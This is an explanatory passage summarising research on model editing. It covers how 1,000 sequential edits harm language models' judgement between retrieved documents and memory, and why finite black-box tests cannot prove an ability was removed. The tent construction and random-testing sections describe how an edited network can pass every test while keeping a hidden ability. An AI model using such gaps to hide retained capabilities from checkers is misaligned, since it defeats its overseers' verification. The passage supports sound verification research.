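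A moderate rise in perplexity is harder to interpret. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had a perplexity of 9.8 before editing. With a cautious version of LoRA, perplexity rose to 29.0, but the score on MMLU, a broad test with four-choice questions, stayed at 62.75 percent. With AlphaEdit, perplexity rose to a similar level, 30.7, but the MMLU score fell to 27.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

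In all, three of the five model-editor pairings Anand ran fell to around chance on MMLU. The other two were MEMIT and a more aggressive version of LoRA, both on Mistral-7B. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and the neighbour scores looked normal, so someone who checked only those two measures would have missed the damage to all three models.

One run is not enough to judge an editor, because the order of the edits matters. Applying the same 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5 and 51.75 percent. Applying edits in batches of 200 gave 57.5 percent. MEMIT and AlphaEdit may also be less fragile at their published settings than in these results, because Anand computed their statistics of ordinary text from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000.

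### Judging evidence after an edit

Many systems give a language model retrieved documents along with each question, and the model may have to choose between a document and its own remembered answer. The usual tests don't measure how well it makes this choice. Anand's main finding is that models got worse at it after 1,000 edits, even for facts unrelated to the edits.

The main test used 174 facts about subjects that did not appear in the edits. The unedited Qwen model had answered all of them correctly and confidently. For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the remembered answer. The others gave an alternative, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with unsupported authority. The measure was the margin

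> log P(alternative | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

A positive margin means the alternative is more probable. For plain false claims, the spread of margins across facts shrank by 36 percent after cautious LoRA and by 38 percent after MEMIT. The average margin understates this change because increases for some facts cancel decreases for others.

A narrower spread would be harmless if the largest margins still marked the most reliable choices. They did so less well after editing. In the quarter of decisions with the largest margins, in either direction, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. A system that answers only when the model is confident would therefore make many more mistakes. To cover every possible cut-off, Anand computed the area under the curve of error rate against the share of questions answered, which is roughly an average error rate:

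| Change to the weights | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Rise in average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| random noise, same size as an edit | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| strongest random noise | 37.25 | 26.0 | 8.8 |

The noise was added to the same layers as the edits. At equal size it did almost no harm, so the size of the weight change does not explain the effect. General damage does not explain it either, because the strongest noise cut the MMLU score by 25 points but harmed the model's choices between documents and memory less than MEMIT did.

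To see which layers were responsible, Anand took MEMIT's changes to five layers and applied each one separately. Each change alone left the spread within 3 percent of its original value, whereas all five together reduced it by 38 percent. Leaving out any one layer's change undid about half of that reduction. Testing each layer separately would therefore have missed the problem.

The problem also appeared in full answers. Anand gave the models three documents with each question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent before editing to 47.1 percent with cautious LoRA and 45.4 percent with MEMIT. This is a harsh test, since real searches rarely return documents that conflict this much.

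The general size of the effect is less clear, as is whether inserting facts causes it. On Mistral, average error rose by 4.7 to 14.9 points after cautious LoRA, depending only on the order of the edits. With aggressive LoRA, training on shuffled answers for 100 edits narrowed the spread as much as training on the intended ones. Anand therefore treats the narrowing as an effect of fine-tuning, but does not report the same control for cautious LoRA.

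### Why passing every test does not prove removal

Even a very large set of tests leaves untested inputs between the tested ones. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) studies edits that should remove one ability, A, and preserve another, B. In the paper's small networks, each ability has its own output, which is positive when the ability is present. Removal succeeds only if output A is zero or negative for every input in a chosen region.

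They prove that no finite, deterministic, black-box test can establish this. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only the network's outputs, and "deterministic" means that the same outputs always lead to the same next test and the same verdict. The proof adds a narrow tent to output A, using three ReLU units:

> β · [ReLU(x − c + w) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

The tent rises to a height of βw at x = c and is zero at distances of w or more from c. Suppose someone tests x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. A tent with c = 0.505, w = 0.004 and β = 1,000 has a height of 4 and fits between two test points. If output A would be −2 without the tent, it is −2 at every test point but reaches 2 at x = 0.505. Ability A is still present between 0.503 and 0.507.

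Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help a deterministic tester. Suppose the tester approves a network from which A has disappeared. Adding a tent between the inputs the tester tried leaves the outputs at those inputs unchanged, so it runs the same tests on the altered network and approves that too. With more than one input variable, the tent depends on only one of them, so the same argument applies.

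Uddin and colleagues built such a network with two inputs. It passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, and they proved that ability B was intact. But ability A survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which lay between grid points spaced 0.002 apart.

They also looked for similar failures in networks produced by ordinary training. They found none among 160 edited networks with two or three inputs. Of 160 with four or five inputs, three passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random inputs and the checks on ability B, even though ability A survived. It survived in areas so small that two million random inputs missed them.

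### Proving the effect of an edit

To find these cases, Uddin and colleagues encoded the network for a solver, representing each weight as an exact fraction and each ReLU as two cases, active or inactive. The solver searches for an input that breaks the requirement, and either finds one or proves that none exists. Patch networks guarantee locality by design, but an ordinary weight edit needs a separate proof for each network.

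In a network with one hidden layer, part of what an edit changes follows directly from the weights. If a unit feeds only output A, removing that unit leaves output B unchanged at every input.

Shifting the hidden biases, one form of *steering*, has a different effect. If the shifted units also feed output B, B changes in proportion to the size of the shift until a unit switches on or off. Suppose B = h₁ + 2h₂ and the two units' sums at some input are 3 and 1, so B is 5. Lowering both biases by s reduces B by 3s until s reaches 1, when the second unit switches off and B is 2. Beyond that, B falls by 1 for each unit of s.

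A stronger shift can even restore an ability that a weaker one removed. In one of Uddin and colleagues' examples, output A is

> −1 + 4ReLU(1 − s) − 4ReLU(2 − s) + 2ReLU(3 − s)

This equals 1 before the shift, −1 at s = 1, 1 at s = 2 and −1 at s = 3, so testing one strength does not show what a larger one would do.

In deeper networks, later layers can mix the effects of different units, so removing a unit can affect both abilities. A solver can still prove that an edit works, but only for very small networks. For a simplified transformer, the researchers measured how long it took to prove a single claim about the unedited model for every possible input sequence:

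| Width | Attention heads | Sequence length (tokens) | Exact inputs | Inputs with slight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | over 300 s |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | over 300 s |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | over 300 s | over 300 s |

The solver stopped after 300 seconds. A faster method, *bound propagation*, computes limits that the outputs can't exceed. Any proof it gives is valid, but it may fail to prove a true claim. Uddin and colleagues used it to check a standard transformer with two layers, four heads and a width of 64, which is still much smaller than a real language model. They proved that the removal held for any noise of up to 0.0091 in the numbers representing the tokens, and an attack broke it at 0.03. Replacing even one token changes those numbers by at least 2.94, so a proof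 that covers small noise around one prompt doesn't extend to another prompt.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the ability, such as "the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks", rather than an inexact one like "the answer is harmful".

### What random testing can establish

Random testing can put an upper limit on how common an edit's failures are, but it can't prove that there are none. If a share p of inputs fails, the chance that m independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.1 percent and m = 3,000, this is about 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs fail. For m tests without a failure, the limit at the same confidence is about 3/m. For the networks with small surviving areas, two million tests without a failure gave a limit of 1.5 in a million.

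Rare failures remain easy to miss. If one input in a million fails, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

The theorem does not cover testers that choose inputs at random and adapt to the results. They can do better than a fixed grid if the outputs help them locate a failure, but a tent has no effect on the results until a test lands on it. Suppose such a tester makes at most 1,000 tests, and divide the region into a million thin strips. The tests reach at most 1,000 strips in any run, so at least one strip has no more than a 0.1 percent chance of being reached, and the tester would almost always miss a tent there.

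The 3/m limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests are a sample of ordinary questions, the limit doesn't cover prompts designed to bring back the old behaviour. The tests must also be new, so an editor who keeps adjusting an edit until it passes a particular set needs a fresh sample to estimate how often the edit fails.
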